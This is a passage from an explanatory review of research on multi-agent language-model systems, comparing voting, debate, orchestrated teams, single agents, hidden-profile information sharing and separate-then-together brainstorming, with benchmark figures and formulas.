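The easiest repair is to add a sentence to the prompt. Becker and colleagues told agents that the extra information they had received might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. It made no significant difference when the passage was true or absent, so a builder can include it without knowing whether the sources are good. It helped less when only one agent was misled, since the other two usually outvoted it anyway.

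They also tried adding a checker, an extra agent that lists unsupported claims before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never made a group more accurate, and on the moral questions it lowered the accuracy of Llama and GLM by seven to eight points. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the agents having already stated their solutions before the list arrived.

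## When does a conversation, or a single agent, do better than working apart?

A conversation has a clear advantage when each agent holds facts that the others need. A single agent tends to do better when each step of a task depends on the one before, or when it can read all the evidence itself. The debates described so far provide little evidence about either case, because their agents mostly answered short questions from the same prompt.

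### Agents that use tools

Kim and colleagues tested agents that search, edit files and run commands over many steps. The revised version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. The nine models range from GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four team layouts. In the independent layout, three agents work in isolation. In the decentralised layout, three agents debate for three rounds. In the centralised layout, an orchestrator directs three subagents. The hybrid layout also lets those subagents message each other.

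| Benchmark | One agent's score | Isolated agents | Peer exchange | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

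The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the 9.2% gain in web research is only three percentage points. On PlanCraft, even the best team layout, the hybrid, scored 39.1% lower than the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, a sixth benchmark made up of command-line tasks, isolated agents gained 1.7% and the orchestrator lost 19.2%. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench had only 20 tasks per configuration, and the margin of error for a single configuration is about 20 points.

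The transcripts suggest why finance and crafting had such different results. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which all of them could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, so two of the three did nothing useful. In finance, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. The finance agents were dividing up the work, so their gain doesn't show that agents attempting the same problem should talk to each other.

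Some of the gain may also come from extra work. Kim and colleagues write that they equalised the maximum number of iterations between teams and single agents, but their listed settings cap a single agent at 10 iterations and allow an orchestrated team's subagents up to 45 in total. On average, orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns and single agents took 7.2, although they report the same average number of reasoning tokens for both.

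#### Isolation without a vote

The isolated agents did worse than a single agent on four of the six benchmarks. This is not evidence against voting, because this layout joins the agents' outputs without comparing them.

Joining outputs did little harm in finance, probably because graders score those answers against a list of required points, and three reports cover more of the list than one. The effect also depends on the model. When Kim and colleagues later ran web research with three newer models, isolated agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%). A test of separate work on these benchmarks would need at least a vote or a judge at the end. A later section covers how a judge should read long records of tool use.

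#### Seventeen times as many errors?

Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for orchestrated teams. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues also divide a team's failure rate by the single agent's, which gives a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all six benchmarks, isolated agents failed 63.0% of tasks, single agents 53.4% and orchestrated teams 53.7%.

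The larger figure, 17.2, is also hard to interpret. It is the study's highest amplification factor, but it belongs to the one layout in which agents never communicate, and the study records no coordination failures for that layout. Once the analysis accounts for the other measurements, the amplification factor has no significant effect on performance. The 17.2 is therefore not a reason to expect a vote among isolated agents to fail.

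#### Predicting the best layout

Kim and colleagues also fitted a 20-parameter equation that predicts a configuration's score. Its inputs include the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in scores, or 41.3% with a capability measure based on these same benchmarks. A four-parameter version using only capability and the number of tools and agents explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures add very little to the prediction.

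The equation is better at ranking layouts. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. For the three newer models, though, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid would be the best layout for web research.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is plausible because a team has fewer mistakes to correct when each agent is usually right. But the term for this effect in their equation is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks (p rises from 0.004 to 0.105). Workbench and Terminal-Bench are also exceptions to the rule. Peer exchange helped on Workbench despite a single-agent score of 62.9%, and an orchestrator hurt on Terminal-Bench despite a single-agent score of 34.4%.

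### Facts that only one agent has

Agents that divide up a financial question end up knowing different things. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes the same situation among robots with different sensors, and among coding agents that read different files because the whole project is too large for one context window. A vote can be useless in these cases, since every agent may be wrong because it lacks a fact that another agent has.

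Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose a place of safety. West City lies across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill up a driveway. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. In addition, each agent has one fact of its own:

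- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, but each fact alone rules out very little. For example, the high river is a reason to avoid the bridge only if the agent also knows about the dam. On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents answering alone were right 0.8% of the time. Adding more agents with the same facts would not help, and neither would a perfect judge, because almost no candidate answer is correct.

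Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition formally. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the facts that every agent has, and $X_i$ the facts that only agent $i$ has. If

$$I(Y;\,X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0,$$

the private facts add no information about the answer to what everyone already knows, and no conversation can add any either. The condition concerns the private facts taken together. Suppose three agents each see one coin flip, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two flips reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it.

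This result applies to an ideal reader that extracts everything from the facts it has. A real model can overlook something in its prompt until a peer points it out, so discussion among agents with identical prompts can still help.

#### Agents rarely share what they know

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks and ran it on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share of them.

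After discussion, the teams were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion, still 31 points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5-nano did not improve with discussion. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to human groups, discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still below the 60.4% scored by people who had all the facts. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

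Longer discussion did not fix this. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 23.3% at 15 rounds, then fell to 13.3% at 20. Telling the agents to share all information raised accuracy to 46.7%. Teams of three reached 51.4% accuracy and teams of seven 2.3%, but they worked on different tasks, and there were only seven tasks for teams of three and five for teams of seven.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent's first message include everything it knew. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. This is close to separate-then-together collaboration, except that the agents pool their evidence before they decide. If each agent's private facts are short enough to copy, an orchestrator can put them all in one place and may not need a conversation.

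Copying everything is often impossible, so Li and colleagues also tried a short protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. The agents then summarise the evidence and vote. Accuracy on the same 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

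Gains this large are unlikely on ordinary problems. In a hidden-profile task, the shared facts always favour a wrong option, so an instruction to doubt the favourite always steers agents away from a wrong answer. When the favourite is right, the same instruction could do harm. The 18 tasks also seem harder than the rest of the benchmark, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full set without the protocol.

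*Consilience* (2026) uses a more elaborate method of controlling the discussion and reports a stronger result. On 11 of 12 models, teams using the best version of that method matched or beat a single agent that had all the facts, by 13 points on average. Such an agent can still miss a fact or decide too early, and sharing the evidence in stages may prevent that. Weaker models may not do as well. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with an open model, agents that debated with split evidence scored worse than random guessing among four options. They also did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content.

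### One agent with all the evidence

Agents in most teams don't start with private facts, because each one receives the full question. The alternative to such a team is one agent that uses the whole budget on a single line of thought. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared the two at the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions, taken from FRAMES and MuSiQue, required linking several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70B distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

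They tested five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. In the subtask team, agents work on separate parts of the question in parallel. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work in parallel, and another agent combines their work. The ensemble team uses the separate-then-together design, and a judge picks one answer.

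| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Roles | Ensemble | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

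The figures are averages over the models and both sets of questions. The single agent leads at every limit except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The ensemble is 8.5 points behind at 1,000 tokens but only 0.6 behind at 10,000, because splitting a small budget leaves each agent too few tokens to work out an answer. A single agent stops improving at around 2,000 tokens, so any tokens beyond that could go to additional agents without loss, though in this test the extra agents brought no gain.

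The ensemble's judge saw only final answers, and Tran and Kiela didn't test a majority vote, so separate work may do somewhat better than the results in this column. The token limits are maximums, and single agents typically used fewer tokens than the teams. Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and the single agent scored 41.9%. A single agent prompted to analyse the question before answering reached 45.5%.

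#### Why a summary can lose, and sometimes gain

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If an agent writes a message $M$ from its context $C$, the message can't contain more information about the answer $Y$ than the context did:

$$I(Y;C) \ \ge\ I(Y;M).$$

An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. This argument doesn't apply to hidden-profile tasks, because no agent starts with the full context. Real models also read imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up with single agents when the context is hard to use.

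They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue by damaging the context. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random tokens or blanks, the sequential team overtook the single agent. When they added sentences on the same topic that didn't help answer the question, the single agent stayed ahead. Unhelpful sentences like these are much closer to what agents meet in practice than text that is 70% noise, so the sequential team's advantage probably matters less than it seems.

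Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the same trade-off for agents that work on consecutive parts of a task. A single agent carries its whole history into each new step. In a team, each agent starts fresh with a message $m$ that summarises the previous agent's history $M$. Their formula for the gain at each handover is

$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m).$$

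The first term is how much history the summary leaves out, which counts as a benefit because it removes clutter. $\Delta(m)$ is how much useful information the summary loses, and $\beta$ is a weight that grows with the model's ability. A weak model that gets lost in a long history gains from a short summary, while a strong model can find what it needs in the history and is mostly hurt by the omissions.

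The formula measures a gain in this trade-off but doesn't predict accuracy, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Yu and colleagues ran 18 comparisons over five agent benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. One control used the same sequence of subtasks but kept a shared history, which separates the effects of summarising and planning. Teams consistently outperformed this control when the summaries kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. Their advantage shrank or reversed when the summaries dropped something important.

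### Can the first answers show when to discuss?

Different methods succeed on different questions, which average scores don't show. In Tran and Kiela's runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. Choosing the better method for each question would have scored 39.2%, six points above the single agent. Ideally, an orchestrator would make this choice before spending compute on a discussion.

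Hu and colleagues studied that choice with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, in the experiment that compared one answer, a vote of three and a debate. On MuSiQue, choosing a method that got the question right whenever there was one would have scored about 14 points above the best single method for both models. Part of that gap is luck that no orchestrator can capture, because even if the same vote were run twice, only one run would get some questions right.

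The cheapest available signal is whether the three votes agree.

| Model and votes | Questions | Vote right | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Right answers that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all agree | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Llama, two agree | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| Llama, all differ | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral, all agree | 98 | 74% | 5 | 8 |
| Ministral, two agree | 109 | 52% | 8 | 16 |
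| Ministral, all differ | 93 | 19% | 14 | 9 |

The reason that debate helps mainly when all three votes differ is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that discussion corrects a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if these rates are constant, a round of discussion raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy $p$ satisfies

$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

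Over all 300 questions, debate corrected 26% of Llama's wrong votes and made 31% of its right votes wrong. At those rates, debate adds right votes only when fewer than 46% are right beforehand. When all three votes differ, there are about 62 wrong answers that debate could correct and 12 right ones it could spoil. For Ministral the threshold is 44%.

Disagreement therefore indicates how likely the vote is to be wrong, but not whether debate can correct it. Debate corrected Llama's wrong votes at nearly the same rate at all three levels of agreement (28%, 25% and 26%). It corrected 47 in total, and on 31 of those questions at least two of the three answers had agreed. A rule of debating only when all three answers differ misses all 31. (Hu and colleagues' abstract describes the 31 as unanimous, but their own counts show 17 unanimous votes and 14 two-to-one.) The rule achieved 11% of the gain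 possible from always choosing correctly between voting and debating with Llama, and 19% with Ministral.

Hu and colleagues tried to beat the simple rule by training classifiers on the votes and on the lengths of the question and its context. None beat it on both models, though 300 questions are too few to train on. They also took Llama's 127 unanimous answers and asked the model to give a reason each might be wrong, then decide whether to change it. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The prompt may have pushed it towards changing, and they didn't try the opposite wording, but this version of the test is useless for deciding when to debate.

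The rule does save money. At the prices Hu and colleagues paid, voting on 10,000 MuSiQue questions costs about $13 and debating them costs about $32. Voting on all of them and debating only the quarter on which Llama's votes all differ would cost about $21.

### Private feedback, then a vote

An orchestrator can combine isolation with discussion. *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the agents into three pairs that never see each other's work. In each pair, an actor answers the question, a critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it four times. One pair aims for a direct solution, another for an answer grounded in the evidence, and the third solves the question again and checks alternatives. The system takes a majority vote over the three final answers, and if all three differ, it returns the direct pair's answer.

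A mistaken argument can therefore mislead one pair but not all three. The design also fits the earlier finding in *The Cost of Consensus* that agents who revised their own work did better than agents who read their peers' answers.

Ren and colleagues trained the actor-critic pairs on questions from MMLU and tested five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The three pairs averaged 76.3%, 1.8 points more than a single trained pair, and did better in 24 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the benefit came from the critics' comments. With the same trained actors, a vote over the first answers scored 72.6%, and a vote after one round of comments scored 75.9%. Three more rounds added only 0.4 points, because the later comments spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected. Training mattered less, since an untrained critic already provided most of the gain.

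The vote across pairs contributed less. On average, it scored 0.6 points above each model's best pair, and all three pairs gave the same answer on 70% of questions.

The test can't show that keeping the pairs apart caused the improvement, because Ren and colleagues didn't test pairs that could read each other's work and didn't match the amount of compute. Three pairs make 27 model calls per question, while the single pair makes nine. A vote among 27 independent answers, or among three identical pairs, might have done as well. The scores for ordinary debate are also averages over the debating agents, without a final vote, which makes debate look weaker than it would be in use.

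On 86.1% of questions, at least one of the three pairs had the right answer, almost ten points above the vote's score.

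## Does working apart first give better ideas?

Most of the tasks so far had a right answer, so an orchestrator could count votes and a researcher could score the result. Neither works if we ask five agents for new products to sell to students, because the idea that three of them propose is probably the most obvious one, and there is no answer key. A user looking for a product to develop also needs only one or two outstanding ideas and can throw the rest away, so a method that gives one brilliant idea and thirty bad ones may be more useful than a method that gives thirty decent ones.

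Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, model each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The quality of a group's final pick then depends on how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how widely they vary, and how well the group can tell which are best. The number of ideas matters a lot. If one idea in twenty is outstanding, a group with 12 ideas has a 46% chance of holding at least one ($1-0.95^{12}$), and a group with 28 has a 76% chance. Much like oracle accuracy, this chance only measures whether a good option is present, and the group gains nothing from an outstanding idea that nobody recognises.

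### Ten minutes alone, then twenty together

Girotra and colleagues tested the model on 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in groups of four. In the team condition, a group worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid condition, its members worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then spent 20 minutes sharing them and thinking of new ones. Every student took part in both conditions, inventing sports products in one and products for dorms and apartments in the other. At the end of each session, the group spent five more minutes agreeing on its five best ideas.

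The students produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 MBA students rated them for business value, and 88 college students rated how likely they were to buy each product. Both panels used ten-point scales.

| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average idea, business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average idea, purchase intent | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Five best ideas, business value | 6.03 | 5.18 |
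| Five best ideas, purchase intent | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Five chosen ideas, business value | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| Five chosen ideas, purchase intent | 4.95 | 4.63 |

The hybrid groups produced 2.4 times as many ideas (Girotra and colleagues write "about three times"), and the ideas were slightly better on average. The difference in quality between the two kinds of group was about three times as large for their five best ideas as for their average idea, so measuring only average quality would have missed most of the benefit.

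Much of that benefit disappeared when the groups had to choose. On purchase intent, the hybrid's lead fell from 0.90 points to 0.32. On business value, the team's choices were slightly ahead, by a margin that was not statistically significant. The chosen ideas were hardly better than the average idea in either condition. (The selection figures rest on 5,720 ratings of business value, while five ideas per group would account for only about 2,200, so they probably also include ideas that individuals picked for themselves before the group met.)

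The groups' own rankings correlated very weakly with the panels' ratings, at 0.16 to 0.18 for hybrid groups and 0.08 to 0.10 for teams. Girotra and colleagues conclude that hybrid groups are better at recognising good ideas, but this is the weakest of their findings because their significance tests appear to compare each correlation with zero, not with the other. They also found that the rankings people made alone predicted quality better than either kind of group ranking.

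Advocates of brainstorming often say that people in a group improve each other's ideas. To test this, three coders sorted every idea by three features, including product type and main benefit, and counted how many it shared with the idea just before it. Ideas in teams followed on from each other more (2.41 shared features against 2.20). This didn't lead to more ideas or better ones, and on one of the two quality measures it made them worse. But the count misses an idea that builds on something from ten minutes earlier.

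The experiment had no condition in which people worked alone for the whole 30 minutes, so it can't show whether the 20 minutes together added anything.

Girotra and colleagues cite three explanations from earlier research for why groups produce fewer ideas. Only one person can speak at a time, some members let others do the work, and some keep quiet for fear of criticism. The first hardly applies to agents, because five agents can write at once and an agent that waits its turn uses no tokens. If an orchestrator gives every arrangement the same number of turns, it removes most of the hybrid's advantage in the number of ideas, which was its largest advantage in the human experiment. Working apart then has to help by making the ideas more varied or better.

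### The same design with two agents

The brainstorming system from Straub and colleagues fixes the number of turns in this way, at 30 in every mode. In its separate-then-together mode, the agents work apart for the first 10 turns, the same one-third share as in the student experiment. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and answered one question, about how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals.

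The first measure, cluster purity, shows how much the two agents' ideas differ. The researchers converted each idea into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped similar ideas, and checked whether each group came mostly from one agent. A purity near 0.5 means the groups are almost unrelated to which agent had each idea.

| Pair of personas | Separate | Together | Separate, then together |
|---|---|---|---|
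| Dentist and iOS engineer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Doctor and VR engineer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Doctor and nurse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Two generalists | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Two different specialists came up with different ideas when they worked apart, and conversation made their ideas more alike. The generalists' ideas were already alike when they worked apart. Working apart first did little to preserve the specialists' differences, since purity was about the same after the mixed mode as after 30 turns of talk.

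The second measure is the entropy of the themes,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an agent's ideas that fall under theme $i$. It is highest when the ideas are spread evenly. The doctor's entropy was 2.41 when working apart, 2.46 together and 2.52 in the mixed mode. The VR engineer's was 2.62, 2.59 and 2.33. The engineer's drop came from crowding, with 14 of its 25 ideas in the mixed mode falling under just two themes. Adding the two agents' ideas together gives 2.75 bits apart, 2.72 together and 2.56 in the mixed mode, so the mixed mode covered the themes least evenly.

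The generalists' ideas had higher entropy, mostly between 2.7 and 3.2 bits, but Straub and colleagues sorted them into ten themes and the specialists' ideas into eight. That difference alone raises the maximum possible entropy from 3 bits to 3.3.

The mixed mode did best on the third measure, GPT-5's grades from 0 to 10 for the novelty and depth of every idea. GPT-5 graded as a generalist, a UX researcher, a doctor and a VR engineer in turn. On both novelty and depth, the together mode came second and the separate mode last. The doctor and VR engineer scored higher than the generalists. Straub and colleagues publish these scores as colour charts and describe only their direction in the text.

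This is thin evidence for separate-then-together work because it comes from two agents and a single question, with no significance tests. A model also played the graders, two of whom had the same professions as the agents. The depth scale gives higher scores to ideas that spell out a mechanism and its practical limits, which is easier to do late in a conversation, when an agent can build on earlier ideas. A human panel might have preferred the earlier, shorter ideas. The results fit the modest claim that talking makes ideas more detailed but slightly narrows their range.

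### Does conversation make ideas more alike?

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied variety on a much larger scale, with over 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics. In each session, a few agents, usually three, discussed a topic and wrote one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each set-up and measured how much the 50 proposals differed.

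They used the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of effectively distinct items in a set. It starts from a table of how similar each pair of proposals is, divides the table by the number of proposals, and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The score ranges from 1 for fifty identical proposals to 50 for fifty completely unrelated ones. In comparisons between two sets of proposals, it matched the majority judgment of five PhD students 87% of the time.

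Variety was low everywhere. Fifty proposals on one topic typically amounted to about two or three distinct ones, and increasing the team from three agents to seven raised the average only from 3.09 to 3.32.

The agents' roles had a larger effect on variety. With the model DeepSeek-V3 and the proposals on all topics pooled, teams playing first-year PhD students scored 8.08 and teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were slightly better (8.50 out of 10 against 7.88), but DeepSeek-V3 itself was the judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower variety to hierarchy. In about 61% of sessions with a designated leader, an agent opened a turn by agreeing with or building on what came before, and phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. When senior researchers talked as equals, their proposals were slightly more varied than those of juniors. The ranking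 also depends on whether topics are pooled. Teams with a leader produced more varied proposals than teams without roles across all topics (6.93 against 5.57), but less varied ones within each topic (2.29 against 3.09).

Chen and colleagues directly test working apart first in one of their formats, which borrows from the nominal group technique and has agents write the first round without seeing each other's work. They conclude that designs of this kind consistently give higher diversity. This format did produce the most varied opening round, but the final proposals support the conclusion less well.

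| Variety of final proposals within a topic | Agents see everything | Blind first round | Standard discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 | not in this test |
| DeepSeek-V3, PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 | not in this test |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 | 1.66 |

Blind writing beat the standard discussion on GPT-5.1, but it never beat the format in which agents saw the whole conversation from the start. With senior researchers, it was behind on all 20 topics. The blind version also differs in keeping a leader out of the discussion until the fourth round. Still, the most likely explanation is that three copies of a model writing blind all start near the ideas that model produces most often, and the discussion then merges their drafts into a single compromise, so any variety among them doesn't help.

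Mixing models had a larger effect. Teams of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all playing PhD students, scored 3.40 within topics, against 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and their ideas were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller run on five topics, mixing models produced a similar gain for experts from different fields (2.94 against 2.20) but none for the students.

#### A thousand rounds with no topic

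Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no task, and the researchers repeated this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the last 500 rounds, the meaning of the text was on average only 0.19 away from that of the first ten rounds, on a scale where 0 means no movement, even though the agents kept using new words. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely, by 0.14 on the same kind of measure.

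Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of fix, including higher temperature, different prompts, more agents, mixed models and training for diversity. None reliably widened the range of meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary 36 times as large, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Diversity training pushed separate runs further apart, but only because each run broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

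"Collapse" is a strong word for some of this. The conversations levelled off a short distance from the start, but the variety of meaning within them fell only slightly, by 0.02 on a scale whose maximum is 1. A conversation with no subject for 1,000 rounds is also very different from a 30-turn brainstorm. A control with one agent, which read back only its own output, matters more for working apart. Its text also moved away from the start and then levelled off, so an agent working alone on one long history can get stuck too.

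### When discussion does improve ideas

None of this shows that discussion makes an idea worse. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of agents with 341 from 114 human teams. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving, and coping with an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style to hide its source, and five trained human judges rated its novelty and usefulness. The creativity score is the product of these two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

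Teams of agents scored 0.297 on average and human teams 0.151. Nearly all of the difference was in novelty (0.532 against 0.309), as their usefulness was about equal. Most of the advantage came from the models rather than teamwork, since a single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253. The best team set-up raised GPT-4.1 to 0.298 and raised OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its high-effort setting, from 0.306 to 0.345. Those gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best set-up after seeing the scores. The human teams had at most 12 minutes per task and appear to have worked together throughout, which Girotra and colleagues found works less well for people than working apart first.

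The discussion format made a large difference for GPT-4.1. In the table, each score for open, instructed or progressive discussion is the score without discussion plus the estimated gain.

| Format | What the agents do | Creativity, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | Write ideas, rate all of them, submit the top-rated one | 0.212 |
| Open | Talk freely, then one agent writes up the result | 0.225 |
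| Single agent | Works alone | 0.253 |
| Instructed | Take turns to accept, modify or replace the current idea | 0.277 |
| Progressive | Write radical new ideas separately, then refine the most novel | 0.296 |
| Iterative | Propose a new idea each turn, rate it against earlier ones, keep the best | 0.308 |

Pooling ideas and letting the agents pick one did worse than using a single agent, and so did free conversation. The picked ideas scored 0.313 for novelty, about the same as the human teams' ideas, which suggests that the agents favoured safe ideas when rating. The two best formats both push agents to propose something new without requiring them to compromise, and in the progressive format they do this largely by working separately. Longer discussions use more tokens, but the differences remained after Hu, Jiang and colleagues accounted for this.

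In some of the study's set-ups, agents began by writing ideas independently. In others, they saw earlier ideas and had instructions to produce different ones, and some set-ups skipped this first phase. The main comparison between formats combines these versions, so it can't show whether working apart first helped.

Larger teams did no better: three GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.280 and six scored 0.271. Giving each agent a different persona didn't change the overall score either, but it lowered novelty from 0.541 to 0.480 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.585. Straub and colleagues' graders rated ideas as more novel when agents had personas, but those personas were professions suited to the question, while the ones here described the creative styles of real people.

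Hu, Jiang and colleagues also found that conversations covering several themes led to more creative ideas than those that stayed on one. In one of the best conversations, about plastic waste, the agents moved from economic incentives to blockchain to biotechnology to living organisms, and their final idea scored 0.551. Another team with the same model, format and task kept refining one concept and scored 0.090.

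These results are compatible with the collapse studies. Chen and colleagues measure how much 50 finished proposals differ, while this study measures how good one finished idea is. Discussion can improve each team's idea and still lead many teams to similar ones. It may therefore help a user who wants a single polished proposal, but a user who wants a broad list of options should collect the ideas before any agent reads another's.

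### When to end the separate phase

None of these studies varied the length of the separate phase. Girotra and colleagues and Straub and colleagues both gave it a third of the session, and neither study shows that a third is better than a half. A proper test would keep the total number of turns fixed, vary the share of separate turns from none to all, and have people rate the results on several questions.

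Until then, it makes sense to stop when new ideas become rare. Under the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next idea will be new is roughly the number of ideas that have come up exactly once divided by the total number of ideas so far, counting repeats. If five agents list six ideas each, and 12 of the 30 have come up only once after the orchestrator merges near-duplicates, the next idea has about a 40% chance of being new, so it's worth continuing. If only three have come up once, the chance is about 10%. The estimate is rough because an agent avoids repeating itself within its own list, and because the result depends on what counts as a duplicate.

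Copies of one model will reach that point early. Longer individual sessions probably won't help much, since the single agent in Kong and colleagues' control levelled off. Fresh starts are easy to try, though separate runs of the same model also produced fairly similar ideas in that study. Using a different model, or giving each agent different source material, is more likely to add new ideas.

Before the agents see each other's lists, the orchestrator should save every idea and have each agent rank its own. The students ranked ideas better privately than as a group, although neither set of rankings was good. Saving every idea also keeps unusual ones from being lost when the lists are merged. The agents can then use the discussion to develop a short list instead of choosing a compromise, in a format where they make new proposals and can return to an earlier one.

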